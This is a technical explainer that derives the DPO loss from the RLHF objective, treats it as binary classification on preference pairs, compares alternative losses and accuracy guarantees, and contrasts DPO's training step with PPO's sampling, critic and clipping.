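# The DPO loss: training a language model on preference pairs as supervised classification

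## Preference pairs and the objective behind the loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training lowers a logistic loss, the kind used to fit an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were then using to turn raw language models into assistants. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to move the language model towards responses with high scores. DPO combines these two stages into one. Developers adopted it quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online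 book on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr-β in October 2023 and then Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

The DPO loss is the logarithm of a logistic function of a difference between log ratios, which looks odd at first. Each piece comes from the RLHF objective, and the pieces are easiest to understand in the order they appear in the derivation.

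### The log-probability of a whole response

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the response so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is the product of these:

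π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

The product of several hundred token probabilities is inconveniently small, so software adds their logarithms instead. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A 200-token response that averages −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −100 nats. A model can assign a log-probability to any string of tokens from its vocabulary, including text it didn't write, so it can train on pairs that other models wrote.

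### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). The standard form includes no score and no record of how much better the chosen response was, or why.

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT, ordinary next-token training on good responses) writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks one. Their own experiments departed from this procedure. For dialogue, they reused a public set of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending with two responses by an unidentified large model and a human's choice between them. For film reviews, they used no human labels. Their SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked the four, which gave six pairs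 per opening.

According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a frontier model instead of humans rating the outputs of other models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was made. Strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the developers labeled the top-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

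Geng and colleagues then built preference pairs without a judge, using model size as a proxy for quality. Every chosen response came from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint as Tülu 3, they matched its average score on 11 benchmarks. Their toy experiment shows more clearly what a model can learn from such pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred a response with three headings to one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either response.

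*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, built pairs in this way for its reasoning model, using 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. More supervised training on Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made the Olmo model worse, but Qwen3 32B's responses were still useful as the chosen responses in pairs. The size rule is not always reliable, though. In one comparison in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a preference mix ranked by a language-model judge raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while pairs from a larger and a smaller Qwen3 model raised it by less than 0.2.

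All of these datasets are fixed before training starts. Other developers make the pairs during training. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model being trained writes both responses, and a reward model supplies the probability that one is better than the other instead of a hard label.

### From choices to rewards

People disagree about which response is better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two earlier RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A model of preferences therefore has to deal in probabilities, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins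 a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In RLHF the strength of a response is e^r, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) spells out, where r(x, y) is the response's reward. A line of algebra then gives

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂}) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

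The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of the rewards cannot be inferred from comparisons. In most of statistics this is a small nuisance, fixed by convention, but the derivation of DPO relies on it. The reward there contains a normalizing term that is intractable to compute, and because that term depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

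To fit a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair this means minimising

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response.

### The RLHF objective

With a reward in hand, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

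E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. The positive coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

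Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty helps in practice because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective through the process of generating text, so they turned to reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

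### Four steps to the loss

*The optimum in closed form.* Fix one prompt. The objective is then the average, over responses that the policy writes, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

a sum over every possible response. Its name is the partition function, and its only job is to make the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) add up to one. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) inside the average turns the quantity to be minimised into

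KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy π appears only in the first term, a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This result predates DPO, and Korbak and colleagues had already interpreted it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

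In an invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, their sum Z is 2.79, and the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses, but not for a real language model, so nobody can evaluate the formula for the optimal policy. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Computing Z(x) requires the probability and reward of each of them, plus those of every response of any other length, for every prompt. Averaging over a sample of responses doesn't help much. When β is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so a few rare responses that the sample will probably miss can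 dominate the sum.

*Solving for the reward.* Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable Z(x) is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that depends on the prompt and not on the response.

The rewards of two responses to the same prompt both contain β log Z(x), so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the invented example, the logarithms of π*/π_ref are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03, or log Z, below the true reward, so the differences between them equal the differences between the rewards. When each prompt has only one rated response, there is nothing to subtract and the term has to be learned explicitly, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models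 Alignment* (2024) notes in an appendix.

*Substitution.* The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards, and that difference is now free of Z(x):

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Only this last step needs that assumption, since the relation between reward and policy holds without it. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several responses, in which Z(x) also cancels. The second assumption is that the class of policies under consideration contains π*. The proof ensures this by letting a policy assign any probabilities to responses, but a real network has a fixed set of weights. If it cannot represent π*, minimising the DPO loss and maximising the RLHF objective may lead to different policies.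 The third assumption is that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, since otherwise some of the ratios would be undefined.

### The loss, Δ and the margin

The last formula describes π*, which nobody has. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place (θ stands for the network's weights) and, exactly as in the fitting of a reward model, looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair the loss is

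L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) written where the reward used to be. That quantity is the *implicit reward* of a response. It might seem a cramped way to write a reward function, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that it leaves out nothing that comparisons could detect: among all the reward functions that differ from one another only by an amount per prompt, exactly one has this form.

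The *log-ratio* of a response is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is how far, in nats, its log-probability has risen or fallen relative to the reference model. The *log-ratio gap*, Δ, is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The *margin*, m = βΔ, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m).

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −50, and after some training the policy gives them −42 and −51. The log-ratios are +3 and −1, so their difference, Δ, is 4 nats. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default in their experiments. With that value, the margin is 0.4, the implied probability that the chosen response wins is 60%, and the loss is 0.51.

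## The loss as a binary classifier

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It computes a single number, the logit, from the input and turns it into a probability with the logistic function σ. The loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The DPO loss, −log σ(m), has this form. Its input is a prompt with two responses, its logit is the margin m, and the outcome is always that the chosen response wins.

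Although the outcome is the same for every training pair, DPO can't reach a low loss by giving a constant answer, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of m. A spam filter trained only on spam, by contrast, could get a perfect score by answering "spam" to everything. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss with the two responses in arbitrary order. A label A is +1 if the first response is preferred and −1 if the second is, and the loss is log(1 + e^{−A·m}), where m is now the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Swapping the responses flips the signs of both A and m, so the loss stays the same, and listing the chosen response first is only a convention. A model that ignores the responses has m = 0 for every pair and a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so it can do better only by using some difference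 between the two texts.

### A worked example

Take β = 0.1 and a pair with these log-probabilities, in nats:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Policy after some training | −43 | −46 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −6 |

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero before training. The modelled probability that the chosen response wins is then 50%, and the loss is 0.693, whatever the data.

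After training, Δ is −1 − (−6) = 5 nats and the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

The chosen response lost one nat, though, which leaves it with 37% of its original probability. The loss fell only because the rejected response lost six nats and now has about one four-hundredth of its original probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A policy that gave the two responses log-probabilities of −37 and −40 would have the same Δ and therefore the same loss, even though it had made the chosen response about 150 times more likely than before. So would a policy that gave them −62 and −65.

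### Logistic regression on feature differences

The resemblance to logistic regression becomes an identity for one simple kind of policy. A log-linear policy describes each response by a fixed list of numerical features φ(x, y), multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. The response's probability is then proportional to the exponential of this sum:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_{y'} exp(θ·φ(x, y'))

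The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. If the reference model has the same form with weights θ_ref, the margin is

m = β(θ − θ_ref) · (φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l))

For a log-linear model, minimizing the DPO loss is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs are the differences between the features of the two responses, and the coefficients are β(θ − θ_ref). An intercept would add the same constant to every pair's score, so the model could lower the loss without using the responses, like a spam filter that gives every email the same label.

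Suppose the two features are length in hundreds of words and number of headings, and the chosen response is 100 words shorter than the rejected one and has two more headings. The feature difference is (−1, 2). A reference model with weights (2, 0) assigns higher probability to longer responses, regardless of headings, so it favors the rejected response by 2 nats. Training changes the weights to (1, 2), and the policy favors the chosen response by 3 nats. These are the same gaps as in the worked example. The weights change by (−1, 2), and the dot product of this change and the feature difference is 1 + 4 = 5, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5.

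Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use this equivalence to apply the standard theory of logistic regression to DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the optimal policy is log-linear with weights θ*, the preference labels follow a logistic regression model with true coefficients β(θ* − θ_ref). A developer could estimate these coefficients with any regression package, then divide them by β and add θ_ref to get the policy's weights. With β = 0.1, the division multiplies any error in the coefficients by ten.

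They show that fitting a reward model with a linear reward is a logistic regression on the same feature differences. Under these assumptions, DPO and the first stage of RLHF solve the same estimation problem. They differ in how they turn the estimate into a policy, and DPO's method requires better data coverage. If no pair in the dataset differs in politeness, for example, the regression cannot estimate the coefficient for politeness. A version of RLHF that assumes low values for uncertain rewards can allow for such gaps. DPO does not measure its uncertainty, and the bounds that Zhou and colleagues derive for it require data that cover the differences relevant to every policy in the class.

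A real language model isn't log-linear over whole responses, because its features change during training and it normalises its probabilities at every token, given the tokens before it. Once two responses diverge, their prefixes differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. The margin would therefore not be a linear function of the weights even if developers trained only the network's last layer.

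The DPO loss is convex in Δ because its second derivative, β²σ(m)σ(−m), is always positive. In the log-linear case Δ is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights too, and any local minimum is a global one. In a neural network Δ is nonlinear in the weights, and this guarantee no longer holds. The derivation of DPO identifies the policy at the global minimum, but Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, caution that arguments of this kind rely heavily on global minimisation, whereas training takes local steps.

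### Other losses on the same margin

The goal of a classifier is to get as many pairs right as possible. The loss that counts errors directly is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but its graph is a step with zero gradient on either side, so gradient descent can't use it. Statisticians have long used smoother substitutes, including the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues point out that any of these substitutes can replace the logistic loss in DPO. Applying a loss f from the classification literature to βΔ gives a method for training on preference pairs. Two existing methods have this form. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss of support vector machines, and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss.

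| Loss | Method | f(m) | At m = 0.5 | At m = 3 | Where it stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + e^{−m}) | 0.474 | 0.049 | never |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 0.5 | 0 | at m = 1, then stays at zero |
| Squared | IPO | (m − 1)² | 0.25 | 4 | at m = 1, then rises |
| Exponential | none in 2024 | e^{−m} | 0.607 | 0.050 | never |
| Truncated quadratic | none in 2024 | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.25 | 0 | at m = 1, then stays at zero |
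| Savage | none in 2024 | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 0.143 | 0.002 | never |

The last column shows when a pair counts as solved. Under the hinge loss, a pair with a margin of 1 or more contributes nothing to training. With β = 0.1, that means a Δ of at least 10 nats. Under the squared loss, a pair is solved only at a margin of exactly 1. A larger margin raises the loss again, so a margin of 3 is worse than a margin of 0. Under the logistic and exponential losses, no pair is ever solved, because a larger margin always lowers the loss, though with a shrinking slope. If every label in the data is certain, nothing in the logistic loss itself stops the margins from growing, a failure that IPO was designed to fix.

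Early in training, when margins are small, the logistic loss behaves much like a squared loss, and the two diverge only as the margins grow. For small margins, log(1 + e^{−m}) is close to 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8. At the worked example's margin of 0.5, the approximation and the exact value are both 0.474 to three decimals. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this expression is the squared loss (m − 2)², so DPO begins much like IPO with a target margin of 2, or 20 nats at β = 0.1.

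Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence behind DPO to the whole family, proving that each loss, at its global minimum, gives the policy that RLHF would find with a reward function fitted by that same loss. The fitted reward functions differ. Under the logistic loss, the fitted reward is the true one up to a constant if Bradley–Terry holds. Under the squared loss, a response's fitted reward rises with how often it beats a random response from the data, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds.

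In practice the choice of loss seems to matter less than β. Tang and colleagues labeled a dataset of summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, then trained much smaller models on the labels with each loss at many values of β. They used the preference model to judge the results. All the losses reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. The best β was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for most of the others. In a second experiment, they trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed roughly equally. Both experiments used a single task and models that were small even by 2024 standards, so they are weak evidence about large chat models.

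Tang and colleagues group the Savage loss with the convex losses, but it isn't convex, because it levels off at 1 for badly misclassified pairs, where a convex loss would keep rising. This limits the damage a mislabeled pair can do. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that preference optimization doesn't need a loss that is convex in the margin. They instead require the loss, as a function of probability, to be proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The logarithmic loss in DPO is proper, and their framework lets developers combine other proper losses with other models of human choice, including models in which people may decline to choose. They test the framework only in a toy experiment.

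### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose that 70% of annotators would prefer the first response in a pair. Because the logarithmic loss is proper, its average over the annotators is lowest when the modelled probability is also 70%. That requires a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, or a Δ of 8.5 nats at β = 0.1. Even then the average loss is 0.611, because 30% of the annotators disagree. If all pairs were like this one, a perfect model would reduce the loss on new pairs only from 0.693 to 0.611. A training loss far below 0.611 would be a sign that the model had memorised individual labels.

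Statisticians call the expected loss on new pairs the risk, and its distance from the lowest achievable value the excess risk. Wills and colleagues connect it to what they name contextual preference accuracy, which is the share of judgments that the sign of m predicts correctly. For a policy, this is how often training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, compared with the reference model. It can't reach 100% when people disagree. On pairs with a 70–30 split, the best possible accuracy is 70%. Their bound is

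best possible accuracy − actual accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess risk)

For a single pair, the excess risk equals the KL divergence between the true and modelled preference probabilities. If the divergence is small, the two probabilities must be close. The classifier picks the wrong response only if they lie on opposite sides of 50%, so accuracy approaches its maximum as the excess risk goes to zero. Wills and colleagues present this as a standard property of logistic loss and claim only the application to DPO as new.

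The square root makes the guarantee weak at realistic losses. An excess risk of 0.01 nats still allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point requires an excess risk of no more than 0.00005 nats. Actual accuracy can be much better than the bound. With a 70–30 split, the worked example's margin of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.624 and an excess risk of 0.013. The bound then allows a shortfall of 16 points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the margin has the right sign.

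DPO's margin is the difference between two responses' scores, so it is more restricted than an arbitrary function of the two responses. For any three responses A, B and C, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. People's preferences need not follow this rule. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.85 for each pair and add up to 2.54. The best-fitting scores for these preferences are equal, which predicts 50% for every pair.

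Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without being cyclic. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that A should beat C 84% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the closest fit predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. This fit ranks every pair correctly, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but all three probabilities are wrong.

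Wills and colleagues measure such violations with the triangle-curl, which is the squared sum around each triangle, averaged over random triples. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They show that the lowest excess risk DPO can achieve is at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects how well the network can approximate the best scores, and it shrinks as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which a larger network cannot reduce. If preferences and predictions also stay away from 0% and 100%, the triangle-curl gives a lower bound on this risk too. Their bound for a finite dataset adds the error from having a limited number of pairs, and this error can grow as the network gets larger.

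The assumptions behind these results exclude much of the data developers use. The triangle-curl analysis leaves out pairs on which everyone agrees, because their log-odds are infinite, and it assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the pairs Geng and colleagues built from model size, however, the two responses came from different models. The theory also describes the network that fits the data best, which gradient descent may not find.

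People can have a consistent scale of quality and still violate Bradley–Terry. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators who clicked at random 60% of the time and otherwise always picked the better response would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. The responses still have consistent scores, but the logistic function is the wrong curve for converting score differences into probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats this curve, the link function, as unknown. He describes DPO as maximum likelihood with a logistic link, and a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and the policy that depends on them. One of his alternatives finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy with the best overall fit. With the link unknown, the data no longer determine the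 scale of the rewards, since stretching the scores and the curve together leaves every probability unchanged. Kallus therefore limits the policy's divergence from the reference model directly, where DPO would use β. His experiments, on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 model, are a proof of concept.

### Classifying pairs, ranking them and writing text

A model that classifies pairs well by implicit reward may still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Even if it ranks pairs well by both reward and probability, it may still write poor text. Papers on DPO use "accuracy" for more than one of these abilities, so their results are easy to misread.

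The DPO loss trains a model to give the chosen response the higher implicit reward, but DPO models are often mediocre at this on new pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a pairwise accuracy of 55% for the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO. Two reward models of similar size with a dedicated scoring layer scored higher, with 62% for InternLM2-7B-Reward and 70% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the implicit reward.

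In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison by holding the data, the loss and the starting language model fixed and changing only how the model computes the reward. The implicit version tends to generalise worse, especially when the test data differ from the training data. They find that implicit reward models perform poorly when the specific tokens of a response change. They dispute the explanation that these models do worse because they must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. They argue that an implicit reward model can judge responses well without being able to generate them.

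The policy ranks a pair correctly by raw probability if it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the reference model. Suppose that, early in training, the policy in the worked example gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42.2 and the rejected one −41.2. The log-ratios are then −0.2 and −1.2, so Δ is 1 and the classifier is correct, with a modelled probability of 52%. The rejected response is still 2.7 times more likely than the chosen one because training has not yet overcome the reference model's 2-nat preference for it. By the end of the example, the raw ranking is also correct.

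Even after training, a model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured this raw ranking in several openly available models and found that most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B both scored 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Length explains part of this, because preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. After a correction for length, the two models scored 54% and 53%. Chen and colleagues calculated that models that had optimised the objective perfectly, on the true proportions of human preferences, would typically score above 95% with or without the correction. They consider the raw ranking more important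 in practice than the implicit reward, because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

Neither measure involves any text that the model writes. In the worked example, the reference model gives the two responses a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so almost everything it might write lies outside the pair. The loss contains no term for that other text, and training affects it only through how changes to the network's weights carry over from the pair. This effect can be large, as with the 81 headings per response in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

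The usual test of generated text is the win rate, how often human or machine judges prefer a model's responses to those of another model. Chen and colleagues compared win rate with raw ranking accuracy over the course of training. Early on, while the policy was still close to the reference model, the two rose together. Once the policy had moved far enough away, models that ranked the pairs better had lower win rates. In the summarisation experiment by Tang and colleagues, quality likewise rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, under every loss they tried.

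## A training step without sampling, a value function or clipping

During DPO training, the policy never generates text. PPO, the algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues wanted to replace, starts every iteration by generating text from the policy, and most of its other components deal with problems that result from this step.

### One PPO iteration

PPO for language models usually involves four networks: the policy (which reinforcement-learning papers often call the actor), the frozen reference model, the reward model, and the critic, or value function. The critic estimates how much reward the policy will end up with, given the prompt and the response so far. In the standard setup that *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and the critic as a copy of the reward model.

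*ReaL* (2024), which presents a system for speeding up RLHF, divides one iteration into six operations:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes the log-probabilities of the same tokens, for the KL penalty.
4. The critic estimates the expected reward at each point in the response.
5. The training software uses these numbers to work out which tokens did better than expected, and updates the policy, often in several small steps.
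6. It also updates the critic, so that its estimates move closer to the rewards that the responses earned.

The next iteration starts with the updated policy. Steps 2 to 4 need only one forward pass per network, because the text already exists and a network can process all its tokens at once. Generating a response is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token response takes 500 sequential forward passes.

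### Sampling

The reward that PPO maximises is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). Call it R. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · R(x, y)

Nobody can compute this sum, for the same reason that nobody can compute Z(x). Its gradient can be turned into an average, however. Because ∇π_θ = π_θ · ∇log π_θ,

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

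where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself writes. (R also contains π_θ, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero.) A sample of responses therefore gives an estimate of the gradient. The sample has to come from the current policy, and each update changes the policy, so PPO needs fresh text throughout training.

DPO minimises an average over a fixed list of N pairs:

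L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i −log σ(βΔ_i(θ))

The weights θ affect the value of each term, but not which pairs are in the list or how often each one appears, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. To compute a term, the policy processes an existing response and gives the probability of each token in it, in one forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls this computation teacher-forced and describes DPO as computationally light and easy to scale because of it, provided the preference data is available.

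DPO still needs pairs of responses that a model has generated beforehand. The film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues required 100,000 generated continuations before DPO could start. PPO also needs pairs to fit its reward model, and it then generates more text throughout training. DPO avoids only this second round of generation. A developer can reuse the same pairs to try another β or learning rate, whereas each new PPO run has to generate its own responses.

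### The value function

A gradient estimated from samples is noisy, and the noise can be much larger than the gradient. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, A and B, and a single adjustable weight s, which gives A a probability of σ(s). At s = 0, both have a probability of 0.5. A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25, so a training step should slightly raise the probability of A. An estimate from one sampled response is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 if the sample is A, and 10 × (−0.5) = −5 if it is B. These average to 0.25, but each is at least twenty times as large as the true gradient in magnitude, and the estimate has the wrong sign half the time.

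Subtracting the expected reward, 10.5, from both rewards removes the noise. The two estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.25. Subtracting any constant baseline leaves the estimate unbiased, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. A good baseline is close to the policy's expected reward for that prompt, which the critic predicts.

The critic also makes predictions partway through a response, which helps PPO to assign credit to individual tokens. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, build their estimates from the quantity

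δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward received at step t, V is the critic's prediction before and after the step, and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. If the critic predicts a final reward of 2.6 before a sentence with a factual error and 1.1 after it, the tokens in that sentence have a combined δ of −1.5, ignoring the KL penalty. The *advantage* of a token, which takes the place of R in the gradient, is a weighted sum of its own δ and later ones.

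A critic is another large network to train, and it has to be updated as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to optimise. They also connect it to DPO's derivation through the term β log Z(x), which is subtracted from the reward when the RLHF objective is rewritten as a KL divergence from the optimal policy. They interpret this term as a kind of value function for the reference model. Subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, but leaving it out can make the gradient estimates much noisier. In DPO the term cancels within each pair, so no network has to estimate it.

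In the two-response example, if the reference model has s = 0, then Δ for a pair that prefers A is s. The derivative of the DPO loss at s = 0 is −β/2. This calculation involves no randomness and does not use the reward level of 10 or 11, which caused the noise. A real run still has some noise because each batch contains only some of the pairs, as in any supervised training.

DPO has no replacement for the critic's predictions within a response. Its loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so the gradient for a chosen response raises each token's log-probability with the same coefficient, whether or not that token influenced the annotator's choice.

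Reinforcement learning can also work without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, generates several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that this frees close to half of a run's memory but requires a few extra responses per prompt. GRPO still has to generate and score text during training.

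### Clipping

Because generation is expensive, PPO uses each batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio

ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

which is 1 before the first update and moves away from 1 as the policy changes. The correction is reliable only while the two policies are similar. If nothing limits the ratio, Schulman and colleagues argue, maximising this objective leads to an excessively large update. They therefore maximise

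min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it and that has a positive advantage. Updates can raise its probability to 0.12, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond this, the objective stops improving and the token's gradient is zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the probability falls below 0.08. The minimum in the formula ensures that clipping applies only to changes that would improve the objective. If the probability of the first token had dropped to 0.05 by mistake, its gradient would still push it back up.

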